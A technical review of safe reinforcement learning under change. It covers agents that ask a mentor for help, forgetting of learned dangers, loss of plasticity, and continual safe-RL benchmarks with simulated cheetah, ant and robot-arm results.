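In all these algorithms, the mentor chooses the action rather than approving one the agent proposes. Cohen and colleagues argue that a person may fail to recognise the danger in a complicated sequence of actions when an agent proposes it, even if the person would never carry it out themselves. A mentor who can reliably spot danger could instead veto bad actions, which would interfere less with the agent.

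The mentor also needs time to answer. A rover that takes one step a minute and asks for help on 10 per cent of a million steps would send its operators about 144 questions a day for nearly two years. If the rover has to act before an answer arrives, the guarantee no longer holds.

Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, consider an agent that has no mentor. It can always either do nothing, for a reward of zero, or follow an existing policy that works well in familiar situations. The policy's reward is at most 1 and can be arbitrarily negative, but it changes by at most L per unit of distance between inputs. The algorithm follows the policy only within a trusted region around the familiar inputs, and stops following it in any part of that region once the evidence proves that doing so is harmful. If the inputs come independently from one fixed distribution, the average regret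 tends to zero.

Liaw and Plaut also prove that an agent needs this caution, because one that always acts on its first step can have an infinite expected loss if extremely unfamiliar inputs are common enough. But caution cannot help if every input is far from familiar, because the agent cannot tell whether acting would always earn 1 or would cause a huge loss, and it learns nothing by doing nothing. The approach also requires that doing nothing be harmless, as it is for a rover on level ground but not for an aircraft in flight.

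Similarity is the most delicate assumption. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* gives the example of two spots on X-rays, 3 mm and 3.1 mm across, which would normally carry about the same risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, size alone would be the wrong measure of similarity, and a better description would place the two spots far apart. The agent needs only the distance to the nearest relevant stored case, not the full description, but it must get that distance exactly right. The paper compares this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which is a major open problem. Without local generalisation, a single mistake could be fatal, so the agent would have to avoid mistakes entirely.

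The bound on mistakes no longer applies if the mentor responds to something that no candidate policy takes into account, such as the sound of a failing motor. A richer class of policies makes this less likely, but the computation grows quickly. For a million steps and n = 1, the bound on the number of representatives is 410,000 to the power of the VC dimension, or about 7 × 10¹⁶ for a dimension of 3. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* states that its algorithm, which also relies on a set of representatives, is not ready for practical use.

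### When the world or the mentor changes

Plaut and colleagues allow the payoffs to vary from step to step, but they assume that the mentor's policy is fixed and that local generalisation holds at every step. This means that copying a stored answer must always be about as safe as asking again.

Suppose one of the rover's wheels seizes, and the mentor would now avoid 12-degree slopes. If the input includes the condition of the wheels, and the designers have defined distance so that a seized wheel is far from a working one, no stored answer is close any more. The rover then asks about each kind of slope again, as it should.

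If the input doesn't include the wheels, a slope of 12.3 degrees still looks familiar, and the rover drives up it. Its only protection is the random question in the first step of the algorithm. In a run of a million steps with n = 1, the rover asks such a question with probability 0.1 at each step. If it meets one of these slopes at every step, and each has a 5 per cent chance of tipping it over, it has a 31 per cent chance of tipping over before it next asks. In a run of a billion steps, it asks at random about a third as often, and the chance rises to 60 per cent. Even after the rover asks, one answer may do little to change weights built up over years, and the algorithm never deletes a stored answer.

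Similarly, if a more cautious operator takes over as mentor, the rover keeps acting on the predecessor's answers wherever the ground looks familiar. Delegative learning has a different weakness. It permanently discards any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold, so the agent can't return to that hypothesis if the world changes to match it. The agent may eventually observe something impossible under all its remaining hypotheses, at which point the algorithm's behaviour is undefined. Kosoy suggests that the agent could then go back to considering all the hypotheses equally likely.

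Cohen and Hutter's agent copes best with change in principle. The worlds and mentor policies it considers can depend on the whole history, so they can include a world with seasons and a mentor who is more careful in winter. But the agent must consider the pattern of change possible from the start, and it still asks the mentor for help less and less often.

If changes that the agent cannot perceive keep occurring at a steady rate, the agent seems to need to ask questions at a steady rate too. One simple approach would be to let stored answers expire. Suppose a rover meets slopes of up to 30 degrees, uses a distance limit of 0.5 degrees, and discards each answer after 30 days. It needs up to about 60 stored answers, so it has to ask about two questions a day for as long as it runs. If it also has to account for how firm the ground is, over a range of similar size, it needs about 3,600 answers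 and 120 questions a day.

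## Forgetting a known danger and losing the ability to learn a new one

A rover that asks a mentor keeps the answers in a list, so a new answer about sand doesn't alter an old one about slopes. Most deep reinforcement learners instead store what they learn in the shared weights of a neural network. Catastrophic forgetting can therefore erase what an agent has learned about avoiding a known danger, and loss of plasticity can stop it from learning about a new one.

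### How avoiding a danger leads to forgetting it

*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Gao and colleagues, 2016) describes how an agent can forget a danger because it has learned to avoid it. The agent makes fatal mistakes, trains on them and learns a safe policy. Those mistakes are then rare in the new data it collects. As the network trains on this data, its estimates for the dangerous states can drift because few examples correct them, and eventually the policy becomes dangerous again. An agent that stores its estimates in a table avoids this problem because each entry changes only when the agent updates that state. Any method that shares parameters between states is vulnerable, even a linear model.

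The demonstration is a game called Adventure Seeker. A player stands on a hill at a position between 0 and 1, starting each game somewhere between 0.25 and 0.75. Each turn, the player moves 0.01 left or right, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. The reward equals the position, so it increases toward the top of the hill on the right, but going past either end is fatal and ends the game. The best policy is to go right until some point near the top and left beyond it. A player who heads left from 0.9 has less than a one-in-a-billion chance of drifting over the top, compared with roughly 1 in 200 from 0.98. A player who always goes right falls after about 25 to 75 turns.

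Lipton and colleagues trained a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that learns action values by Q-learning. It quickly found a nearly optimal policy, but as training continued it switched back and forth between that policy and always going right. The rate of falls settled at a constant level. The same thing happened in cart-pole, where a DQN typically had 4,000 to 5,000 catastrophes.

Q-learning assumes the agent will take the best action at the next step, even when it doesn't, and this mismatch is a known source of instability. In a later version of the paper, the team therefore also tested expected SARSA, which evaluates actions under the policy the agent is following, but this did not solve the problem.

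The rate of falls plausibly stays constant because each fall supplies new examples, from which the network relearns to avoid falling before it forgets again.

### How rarely a network sees an old disaster

A DQN already has some protection against forgetting, called experience replay. It stores past steps in a buffer and trains on small random batches of them. Suppose disasters make up 1 in 100,000 stored steps and each batch contains 32 steps. The chance that a batch includes a disaster is

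$$1-(1-10^{-5})^{32}\approx 0.00032$$

or about 0.03 per cent. On average, only one batch in about 3,100 reminds the network of the danger, and all the others can move its weights without any such check.

Replay buffers often keep only the most recent steps. If a buffer holds a million steps, a million safe steps in a row will remove every disaster from it, and the chance of sampling one falls to zero. If the buffer keeps every step, that chance still falls, but more slowly. The next table assumes that the agent had 100 disasters early on and none since.

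| Steps stored | Share that are disasters | Batches of 32 that include a disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 in 10,000 | 0.3% |
| 10 million | 1 in 100,000 | 0.03% |
| 100 million | 1 in 1 million | 0.003% |

If the agent trains on one batch per step, it replays about 7,400 disasters among nearly 2.9 billion examples between steps 10 million and 100 million. It replays the same number between steps 100 million and one billion, but among ten times as many examples.

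Lipton and colleagues found that replaying failures more often did no better than an ordinary DQN, so the scarcity of disasters seems to be only part of the problem. One possible explanation is that replaying the last step before a fall trains the network on a position from which the agent can no longer escape, but the agent has to turn back earlier to stay safe.

### A second network that remembers the danger

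Lipton and colleagues' own remedy, intrinsic fear, adds a danger model, a separate network that estimates how likely a state is to lead to a catastrophe within a few steps. The method works as follows:

1. When a catastrophe happens, the agent adds the last k states before it to a list of dangerous states, and the earlier states of that episode to a list of safe ones. The number k is the fear radius.
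2. After every step, it trains the danger model on a batch that comes half from the dangerous list and half from the safe list. The model learns to give each state s a score d(s) between 0 and 1.
3. It trains the DQN as usual, but subtracts a penalty for entering a dangerous state.

With the penalty, the value towards which the DQN moves its estimate becomes

$$y=r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-\lambda\,d(s')$$

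where s′ is the next state and λ, the fear factor, sets the size of the penalty. If s′ is itself a catastrophe, the target is r − λ.

Half of the danger model's examples show danger, however long ago the last accident happened. The penalty also takes effect before the agent falls, so the agent can approach the edge, be penalised and turn back without another accident. The designers don't have to describe the danger beforehand, but the agent must be able to recognise a catastrophe once it has happened.

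In Adventure Seeker, with a fear radius of 5 and a fear factor of 40, every agent with intrinsic fear stopped falling within 14 games. Fourteen falls with that radius add only about 70 positions to the list of dangerous states, so the memory can be very small.

Cart-pole needed more tuning. With a short fear radius, some agents survived for millions of steps with only a few hundred catastrophes, while others did badly. In the bad runs, the danger model gave a score above 0.5 for exactly the last five moves before a catastrophe, when the agent could no longer recover. In the better runs, it often gave scores between 0.1 and 0.5, which provided an earlier and more gradual warning. The team lengthened the radius to 20. Early episodes lasted fewer than 20 steps, so every state at first counted as dangerous, and the team therefore phased in the penalty over a million steps. After these changes,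 agents with intrinsic fear did far better than ordinary DQNs. The results for both tasks come from five runs.

The results were less encouraging in the third and most complex test environment, the Atari game Seaquest. With a fear factor of 0.5, the agents had about as many catastrophes as ordinary DQNs but earned much more reward. They seemed to have fewer catastrophes at first, then switched to a style of play that scored higher but led to more of them.

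### What fear can cost

A penalty for danger could make an agent so timid that it earns very little. Lipton and colleagues prove a limit on this loss. Let ε be the fraction of time that the best policy without fear spends in the danger zone. If the agent then finds the best policy under the penalty, its loss of reward is at most

$$\lambda\,\varepsilon$$

The original best policy receives a penalty of at most λ on a fraction ε of its steps, so the penalty lowers its average reward by at most λε. The fearful policy has the highest average reward with the penalty included, so it does at least as well as the original policy on that measure. Because the penalty is never negative, the fearful policy's average reward without it is at least as high, and is therefore at most λε below the original policy's.

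With λ = 40, if the best policy enters the danger zone on one step in 10,000, fear lowers reward by at most 0.004 points per step. If it enters on one step in 100, the limit rises to 0.4 points, nearly half of what a player earns at the top of the hill. The bound is most useful where the best policy stays well away from danger. It is less useful for cases like the robot barber that Lipton and colleagues imagine, which earns more for a closer shave until it cuts someone.

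The theorem also does not limit the number of catastrophes. An agent with a small fear factor may still enter the danger zone if the reward there is high enough, which may explain the Seaquest result.

Their second theorem allows for errors in the danger model. With probability at least 1 − δ, the model's average error after training on N examples is at most

$$3200\;\frac{\mathrm{VC}+\ln(1/\delta)}{N}$$

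where VC is the VC dimension of the class of danger models. For a VC dimension of 10 and 95 per cent confidence, the bound on the error falls below 1 per cent only after about four million examples. These examples come from the states that the agent's previous policy visited, so Lipton and colleagues add a term for how much the visited states change from one update to the next. They expect this term to shrink as learning settles down. In a continual problem it may never do so, because the agent has to keep changing its policy.

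### An ant that stops learning to walk

A DQN that forgets the edge of the hill can learn about it again. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) studies networks that gradually lose this ability. Its main reinforcement-learning experiment used a simulated four-legged robot called the ant, which controls the torque at eight joints. The ant earns reward for moving forwards, plus one point for every time step, and loses points for large actions and strong contact forces. An episode lasts up to 1,000 time steps but ends early if the ant jumps too high.

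Every two million steps, the team changed the friction between the ant's feet and the floor to a random value between 0.02 and 2. They sampled the value on a logarithmic scale, so half of the values were below 0.2. The ant had to adapt its gait after each change to walk as fast as possible.

Across 100 runs, an ant trained with ordinary PPO did well until the first change of friction and then performed worse and worse. Part of the cause was Adam, the standard method for setting the size of each weight change. Training computes a gradient, which gives the direction and strength of the change to make. Adam divides a running average of recent gradients by the square root of a running average of their squares. With the usual settings, the average of squares reacts much more slowly. If one gradient is far larger than all those before it, Adam immediately moves the weight by about (1 − 0.9)/√(1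 − 0.999), or 3.2 times the step size. When both averages react at the same speed, with a setting of 0.99, the move is only 0.1 times the step size. Matching the two settings helped a great deal, but performance still declined after the first few changes of friction.

The decline also occurred when the friction stayed the same. Over 30 runs, the average performance of ordinary PPO rose for about three million steps, which is when researchers typically stop such experiments, and then collapsed. After 20 million steps, the ant was failing in every episode.

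Even at constant friction, an agent's data keep changing because its policy does. Dohare and colleagues attribute the collapse in the ant's performance to both forgetting and a loss of plasticity, the ability to learn. The ant must have forgotten a good way of walking, and its inability to find one again shows that it had lost plasticity. The DQNs in Adventure Seeker seem to have suffered mainly from forgetting, since they kept recovering a good policy.

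### Inactive units and growing weights

In the ant's networks, most of the units became dormant. A common type of unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. If such a unit outputs zero for every example, its gradient is also zero, so training can't adjust the weights leading into it, and it may stay dormant permanently. The weights in the rest of the network grew steadily, and learning is often slower when weights are large. Many units also came to duplicate what others already did.

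Dohare and colleagues found the same signs in image classification. In one test, networks had to distinguish a new pair of categories in each task, such as cats and houses. Their accuracy reached 88 per cent on early tasks, but by the 2,000th task they did little better than a simple linear model, and sometimes worse.

However, these signs don't fully explain the loss of plasticity. Dropout, which randomly switches units off during training, made plasticity worse in one test, even though dormant units, weight size and diversity were similar to those in an ordinary network.

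An existing remedy, L2 regularisation, stops the weights from growing by pulling each one towards zero. It largely preserved the ant's ability to adapt, but only when the pull was so strong that its gait stayed mediocre. In another simulated walking task, performance declined despite the regularisation.

The team's own method, continual backpropagation, adds a small amount of renewal to ordinary training. It scores each unit by how much the unit currently contributes to the next layer:

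$$u\leftarrow 0.99\,u+0.01\,|h|\sum_k|w_k|$$

Here h is the unit's output and the w's are the weights on its outgoing connections. Each update then includes these steps:

1. The algorithm counts the units in each layer that are older than a set number of updates.
2. It adds a tiny fraction of that number to a running total.
3. When the total exceeds one, it picks the old unit with the lowest score and gives it new random incoming weights.
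4. It sets the unit's outgoing weights to zero, so that the new unit doesn't disturb the network's output, and resets its age and score.

The age limit protects new units, which start with a score of zero and would otherwise be replaced at once. For the ant, the fraction was one in 10,000 and the age limit was 10,000 updates. With these settings, the algorithm eventually replaces about one unit every 78 updates in a layer of 256. At that rate, it makes 256 replacements in about 20,000 updates, though it may replace some units repeatedly and others not at all.

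Continual backpropagation, combined with mild L2 regularisation, kept most units active and prevented the weights from growing. The ant lost little or no plasticity under changing friction, and at constant friction it kept improving for all 50 million steps. The method was sensitive to the replacement rate, and even the ants that remained plastic did worse whenever the friction changed, then recovered as they adapted.

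The experiments are strong evidence that ordinary PPO can lose plasticity in simulated walking tasks, but weaker evidence about systems with large replay buffers, because PPO keeps little old data. Dohare and colleagues note that a large buffer can hide the effect of new data, and that plasticity loss matters most when the buffer is small or absent.

### Research in 2025 and 2026

Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) write in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* that many measurements correlate with networks' loss of plasticity, but that its causes remain unclear. They study PPO agents that choose each action by adding random noise to a preferred value, with the same standard deviation σ in every direction. They find that σ significantly affects how much plasticity the agents lose, and suggest related explanations for why common remedies work.

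This finding matters for safe exploration because σ also determines how far the agent strays from its preferred action. A designer who reduces σ to keep a robot away from a cliff may also change how well the robot can learn later. The choice of σ therefore shouldn't be based on short-term accidents alone or on reward alone.

*Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (2025) draws on the psychology of human fear, including work on extinction, the process by which a learned fear fades. Rojas and Lee list loss of plasticity as a common topic in continual reinforcement learning, alongside transfer between tasks and decisions in changing environments. They describe balancing stability and plasticity as finding the right amount of plasticity, formally defined as how much observations influence actions. The right amount may differ between skills. For example, a rover needs to relearn how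 to move when a wheel seizes, but it should not have to relearn that cliffs are dangerous.

### When the cure for one failure worsens the other

The most drastic remedy for lost plasticity is to reset the whole network to random weights. Dohare and colleagues cite research in which occasional resets improved performance, provided that the agent kept its replay buffer. They warn that without a large buffer, a reset makes the agent forget everything. Even with a large buffer, the agent would relearn rare dangers slowly. If disasters make up 1 in 100,000 stored steps, 100,000 training batches of 32 steps would contain only about 32 examples of disaster. Keeping the rover parked during this retraining would be safer than letting it drive with a half-trained network.

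Continual backpropagation is gentler, but Dohare and colleagues acknowledge that it "does not tackle the forgetting problem", because it scores units only by their importance for current data. The scoring formula suggests that a rover could lose what it has learned about a danger. Suppose one unit responds only to cliffs, and the rover avoids cliffs for 1,000 updates. The unit's score falls to 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ of its earlier value, or about 0.004 per cent. The algorithm may then replace the unit, which has no effect on level ground but removes the rover's response to the next cliff. This inference from the formula may overstate the risk, because networks often spread what they learn over many units, and units that the rover also uses on ordinary ground would keep their high scores.

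L2 regularisation seems to carry a similar risk. It pulls all weights towards zero, and only training on the current data counteracts this. Weights that matter only near a cliff would therefore tend to shrink while the rover stays away from cliffs.

Dohare and colleagues suggest scoring units over a longer period. For a unit to keep 1 per cent of its score after a million updates without use, the factor of 0.99 in the formula would have to rise to about 0.999995. But such a slow average would protect units that respond to dangers that no longer exist. It would also still score units by how much they are used, even though a unit that prevents one fatal accident a year may be the most valuable in the network.

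Remedies for forgetting can slow the learning of new dangers. A large replay buffer helps the agent retain old lessons, but it also keeps training the agent on conditions that may no longer hold. If the buffer holds ten million steps when the world changes, the next 10,000 steps make up only about 0.1 per cent of the examples, and only about 3 per cent of batches of 32 would include any of them. Elastic weight consolidation, which resists changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks, also makes the network less able to adapt.

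Intrinsic fear could have the same drawback if the entries in its lists never expire. Suppose 12-degree slopes make up a tenth of a rover's safe list and none of the 1,000 states on its danger list. Then a wheel seizes, but the state doesn't include the condition of the wheels. The rover tips over on a 12-degree slope and adds five slope states to the danger list, so such slopes now make up 0.5 per cent of that list. Because the model trains equally on both lists, a perfectly accurate one would give these slopes a danger score of about 0.05. If the safe list kept the same proportions, the score would reach 0.5 only after 23 such accidents. A large fear factor could make even a score of 0.05 deter the rover, but it would also increase the penalty for every false alarm.

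Keeping the record of danger outside the network that chooses actions might help. A designer could renew units in the action network while preserving the list of dangerous states, then use the danger model to retrain the action network before the rover drives again. The list would need a way to add new dangers quickly and remove outdated ones. The danger model is also a neural network that trains indefinitely, so it too could lose plasticity. This suggestion combines the two methods, and neither paper tested it.

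### From lost reward to accidents

Neither Lipton and colleagues nor Dohare and colleagues established how many catastrophes plasticity loss causes, or whether the remedies for it prevent more catastrophes than they cause. Lipton and colleagues counted catastrophes but did not measure plasticity. Dohare and colleagues measured plasticity mainly through reward, which combines the ant's speed, its survival and the force of its movements. The ant failed in every episode after 20 million steps, which suggests that lost plasticity can matter for safety. However, the simulator reset the ant after each failure, and the task included no rare danger that the ant had to remember.

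*Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) connects research on plasticity loss and constrained policies more directly, by treating how fast an agent adjusts as a safety constraint. Speed matters because an agent remains at risk until it adapts. If a change adds a 1 in 1,000 chance of destruction per step, a rover that adapts in 100 steps has about a 10 per cent chance of being destroyed, compared with 63 per cent for one that takes 1,000 steps.

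A direct test of the remedies would need both an old danger and a new one. Researchers could teach simulated agents to avoid a cliff, keep them on level ground for millions of steps, then return them to the cliff and count the falls. They could also make a previously safe surface dangerous and count the accidents before each agent adapted. Comparing agents with and without continual backpropagation on both tests would show whether it prevented more accidents on the new surface than it caused at the cliff.

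## Damaged robots and a coffee mug: safety constraints tested across changing tasks

Coursey and colleagues, who introduced the rover example, have come closest to such a test. They repeatedly changed either the bodies or the tasks of three simulated robots while keeping the safety rule the same. They recorded how much reward each learning method earned, how much it forgot and how badly it broke the rule.

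### Reward, memory and safety in one problem

They describe the changing world as a series of tasks. Each task is a constrained Markov decision process with its own transition probabilities, rewards, costs and cost limits. While the agent trains on task τ, it should find the policy π that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\,V_\pi^{(\tau)}(s)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\begin{cases}V_\pi^{(\kappa)}(s)\ge V_{\pi_\kappa^*}^{(\kappa)}(s)-\varepsilon & \text{for every past task }\kappa\\[4pt] V_\pi^{C_j,(\kappa)}(s)\le d_j^{(\kappa)} & \text{for every past task and the present one}\end{cases}$$

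Here V is the expected discounted return on a task, V^{C_j} is the expected discounted total of the jth kind of cost, and d_j is the limit on that cost. π*_κ is the agent's policy at the end of task κ, and ε is the amount of forgetting the designers will tolerate.

Suppose a rover has learned to earn 100 points on gravel and is now training on sand, with a reward tolerance of ε = 10. It must still be able to earn 90 on gravel, and its expected cost from tipping over must stay within the limits for both gravel and sand. The tolerance does not apply to these cost limits.

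A single policy has to meet all these conditions, which is possible only if the robot can tell from its observations which task it faces, or if one way of acting suits every task. An agent training on sand also can't check its performance on gravel, so the experiments test its memory only when an old task returns.

Coursey and colleagues simplify the problem by assuming that changes are sudden and large, that the agent knows when they happen, and that the limits are soft, meaning they hold on average but allow individual violations. They point out that hard limits would require the agent never to forget safety-critical behaviour.

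### The robots and the scores

| Benchmark | Order of tasks | Steps per visit | Cost at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | Intact, no back leg, intact, no front leg, no back leg, intact, no front leg, intact | 1 million | 1 if faster than 3.21 m/s |
| Ant | The same, but losing both back legs or both front legs | 1 million | 1 if faster than 2.62 m/s |
| Arm with mug | Close a tap, push a button, close a drawer, then all three again | 2 million | Tilt of the mug in degrees, up to 90 |

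The cheetah is a simulated runner with one front leg and one back leg. It earns reward for forward speed, minus a small penalty for large actions. The ant, a four-legged robot like the one in Dohare and colleagues' experiments, has a similar reward.

The experiments removed whole legs so that the agent would have to change how it moved. A cheetah without its back leg, for example, has to crawl. *On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods for Control* (Coursey, Quinones-Grueiro and Biswas, 2025), a pilot for the later study, found that with milder changes, such as a different mass or friction, the agent could learn one policy that worked in every task.

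The third robot is an arm that does household jobs with a coffee mug between it and its target. The mug's position is random, but the agent observes it. The benchmark builds on Continual World, a sequence of ten tasks for a robot arm. The study's algorithms could not reliably learn most of those ten in the available time, even without a mug, so Coursey and colleagues built a new sequence of three easier tasks from Meta World, the benchmark that Continual World is based on.

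Forgetting is the drop in reward between the end of one visit to a task and the start of the next visit to the same task. If a robot finishes a visit earning 2,000 and begins the next earning 1,200, the drop is 800. Coursey and colleagues divide the average drop by how much the robot's reward rose during learning. If the reward rose from −600 to 2,000, the normalised score is 800/2,600, or about 0.31. For the arm, they use the share of successful attempts instead of reward.

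They do not define a similar score for safety. The formal problem limits costs on past tasks, but the total-cost score is the sum of costs during training divided by the number of visits. It therefore combines the costs an agent incurs while first learning to act safely with those it incurs after forgetting how.

The totals seem to add up averages over batches of episodes, so they are useful for comparing methods but not for counting unsafe steps. Plain PPO has a total of 20,007 on the intact cheetah. If that were a count of unsafe steps, PPO would have broken the speed limit on only 2 per cent of a million steps. Yet its final reward of 3,892 implies an average speed of at least 3.9 m/s if an episode lasts the usual 1,000 steps.

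### Algorithms that work within a cost limit

Three of the eight methods come from research on safe reinforcement learning. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) improves a policy in small steps and checks the predicted cost of each step before taking it. From its current policy π_k, it looks for a new policy that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}\big[A^{\pi_k}(s,a)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi_k)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[A_C^{\pi_k}(s,a)\big]\le d,\qquad \bar D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k)\le\delta$$

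The advantage A measures how much more reward an action brings than the current policy's average in the same state, and A_C does the same for cost. J_C is the current policy's expected total cost. The last condition limits how much the action probabilities may change in one update. If the current cost is 20, the limit is 25 and γ is 0.99, the average cost advantage of the new policy's actions can be at most 0.05.

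Lagrangian PPO instead subtracts a multiple of the cost from the objective and adjusts the multiplier during training. The multiplier rises while the cost is above the limit and falls when it is below. This can respond slowly, so a variant called CPPO-PID borrows a formula from industrial controllers:

$$m=\max\big(0,\;K_P\,\Delta+K_I\,I+K_D\,\partial\big)$$

m is the multiplier, Δ is the amount by which the cost exceeds the limit, I is the running total of Δ (never allowed below zero), and ∂ is the rise in cost since the last measurement, or zero if the cost fell. The K's are fixed weights. Suppose all three are 0.01, I starts at zero and the limit is 25. If the cost jumps from 20 to 45, m becomes 0.01 × (20 + 20 + 25) = 0.65. If the cost then falls to 30, m drops to 0.30, while an ordinary multiplier would still be rising.

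All three algorithms rely on costs that they have already measured. None has a mechanism for remembering an earlier task.

### Elastic weight consolidation and its safe variants

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) resists changes to important weights by adding a penalty to the training loss. After task A, the loss for the next task, B, becomes

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathcal{L}_B(\theta)+\sum_i\frac{\lambda}{2}\,F_i\,\big(\theta_i-\theta_{A,i}^{*}\big)^2$$

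θ_i is the current value of weight i, and θ*_{A,i} is its value at the end of task A. The constant λ sets the strength of the protection. The importance F_i comes from N state–action pairs recorded during the old task:

$$F_i\approx\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta_i}\log\pi_{\theta_A^*}(a_n\,|\,s_n)\right)^2$$

A weight is important if a small change to it would strongly affect how likely the agent was to act as it did. With λ = 12.9, the value used for the cheetah, moving a weight by 0.1 adds about 0.26 to the loss if F = 4 and about 0.0006 if F = 0.01. The agent stores a new set of weights after every visit and adds the penalties together, so seven penalties apply to the cheetah's network during its eighth visit.

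The 2025 pilot calculated importance from the last 20 episodes of each visit, whereas Coursey and colleagues use only the last one. If the arm happened to stay far from the mug in that episode, the weights that steer it away from a nearby mug could receive low scores, and later training could then change them freely.

Ordinary EWC also has no term for cost. An agent that has learned to run too fast will remember how to do that too. Coursey and colleagues therefore propose two variants. Safe EWC subtracts the cost from the reward:

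$$r_{\text{safe}}(s,a)=r(s,a)-\beta\,C(s,a),\qquad \beta=5$$

In the pilot, they chose β by dividing the highest reward that PPO with EWC achieved by its highest cost. With this β, the cheetah gains nothing by breaking the speed limit. Before subtracting the penalty for large actions, its reward per step is at most 3.21 within the limit and v − 5 at a higher speed v, so breaking the limit earns more only above 8.21 m/s. With β = 1, it would earn more above 4.21 m/s, a speed that the pilot's fastest cheetahs reached.

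Cost-Fisher EWC leaves the reward unchanged and reduces the importance of unsafe experience by multiplying each term in F_i by 1/(1 + c_n), where c_n is the cost of that step. This is meant to let the agent forget what it did when it was unsafe. However, the cheetah's cost is either 0 or 1, so an unsafe step still counts half as much as a safe one. If the agent breaks the limit on every step, all the importances are halved, which is equivalent to halving λ. The method also gives the agent no reason to avoid costs in its current task.

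### What happened to the cheetah and the ant

Coursey and colleagues ran each method with five random seeds. They tuned the settings on only the first task or the first two, reasoning that designers of a real lifelong learner could not know every condition in advance. The table gives averages over the three tasks for six of the methods.

| Method | Cheetah: reward | Forgetting | Total cost | Ant: reward | Forgetting | Total cost |
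|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2,079 | 0.242 | 7,368 | 3,282 | 0.022 | 9,181 |
| CPO | 1,536 | 0.588 | 496 | 2,709 | 0.303 | 886 |
| CPPO-PID | 1,488 | 0.242 | 577 | 2,689 | 0.013 | 801 |
| PPO with EWC | 2,037 | 0.242 | 6,423 | 3,645 | 0.008 | 11,062 |
| Safe EWC | 1,631 | 0.180 | 393 | 2,690 | 0.051 | 312 |
| Cost-Fisher EWC | 2,067 | 0.221 | 6,294 | 3,740 | 0.006 | 11,209 |

The methods that ignore costs when choosing actions earned the most reward and broke the speed limit far more than the others. Protecting old weights did not make the robots safer. On the ant, PPO with EWC had a higher total cost than plain PPO because it made the ant run faster.

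Coursey and colleagues conclude that current safe methods tend to forget a lot. CPO did, and on the cheetah without a back leg its reward fell by 2,078 on average between visits, more than the 1,657 it finally earned there. But Lagrangian PPO had a forgetting score of only 0.284 on the cheetah, and CPPO-PID matched plain PPO exactly. CPO also differs from the others in ways unrelated to safety. It builds on an older algorithm, trust region policy optimisation, and on the cheetah it used a larger network and more than three times the learning rate. Its forgetting may come from these differences or from how quickly it settled on each new task, so the results don't show that cost limits cause forgetting.

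The benefit of EWC is just as uncertain. Adding it to PPO left the cheetah's average forgetting score at 0.242. The average drop in reward shrank from 1,124 to 903 without the back leg, but grew from 591 to 694 with the body intact and from 266 to 350 without the front leg. These differences are small compared with the variation between seeds.

Safe EWC has the best balance of cost and forgetting on the cheetah, but its total cost of 393 has a standard deviation of 452, so its lead over CPO could easily be chance. The results without the front leg are a warning, because the ranking reversed between the pilot and the later study:

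| Total cost, cheetah without front leg | 2025 pilot | 2026 study |
|---|---|---|
| CPO | 630 ± 299 | 39 ± 39 |
| Safe EWC | 17 ± 20 | 359 ± 613 |

The two papers used different settings, and each figure comes from five seeds. A designer who had read only one paper would probably have chosen the wrong method for the other paper's setting.

The ant results are better evidence for Safe EWC. Its total cost was about a third of CPO's and was lower in all three tasks, while its final reward was nearly the same. The pilot had similar results, but it isn't independent confirmation. The two papers' CPO results for the ant are identical apart from rounding, and the later paper seems to reuse the earlier runs. Slow learning may also explain part of the advantage. In the pilot, the EWC agents moved too slowly during the first four to five million steps to break the limit much, while CPO was already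 running well.

The methods also had different targets. Coursey and colleagues set the cost limit for the safe algorithms at 25 per episode, so CPO may break the speed limit on 25 steps and still meet its constraint, while Safe EWC loses reward for every violation. Safe EWC's lower total cost therefore doesn't mean that CPO failed to meet its constraint.

A low cost can also mean that the robot performs its task poorly. Experience replay, another method tested, uses equal amounts of old and new data in each update. On the cheetah, it had the lowest forgetting score of all the methods, 0.173, and a total cost of 667, but its final reward was only 505. The robot had learned little, so it had little to forget and rarely ran fast enough to break the speed limit. Experience replay ran out of memory on the other two benchmarks.

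Damage has a similar effect. About 90 per cent of plain PPO's cost on the cheetah came from the intact body, because a cheetah with one leg rarely runs fast enough to break the speed limit. The benchmark therefore mostly tests whether an intact robot obeys the limit, which is less of a concern than whether a damaged one can stay safe.

Coursey and colleagues also tried adding the cost to the network's training loss instead of subtracting it from the reward. The total cost on the cheetah rose from 393 to 6,423, and they suggest that the penalty was too weak. A simpler explanation is that the penalty had no effect, since all the results, including the standard deviations, are identical to those of PPO with EWC and no penalty. The simulator has already produced the recorded cost, so if the program adds it to the loss as a constant, it has no gradient and can't change the weights. In that case,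 the experiment doesn't show how well a working penalty in the loss would perform.

### The arm and the mug

On the mug tasks, CPO succeeded 85 per cent of the time and Safe EWC 14 per cent. A surprising result, clearest for the button, does not show up in averages over the three tasks.

| Method | Success, all tasks | Total cost, all tasks | Success, button | Total cost, button |
|---|---|---|---|---|
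| PPO | 89% | 112,210 | 100% | 4,296 |
| CPO | 85% | 68,818 | 100% | 8,388 |
| Lagrangian PPO | 12% | 55,758 | 28% | 121,709 |
| CPPO-PID | 1% | 18,057 | 3% | 4,843 |
| Safe EWC | 14% | 25,014 | 39% | 42,172 |

On the button task, plain PPO always succeeded and had the lowest average cost, although its objective did not include protecting the mug. Safe EWC succeeded less than half as often and had nearly ten times the cost. An arm that learns a direct, reliable movement may knock the mug less often than one that keeps hesitating around it. Results varied so widely between seeds (plain PPO's cost has a standard deviation of 6,958) that the order could change in another experiment.

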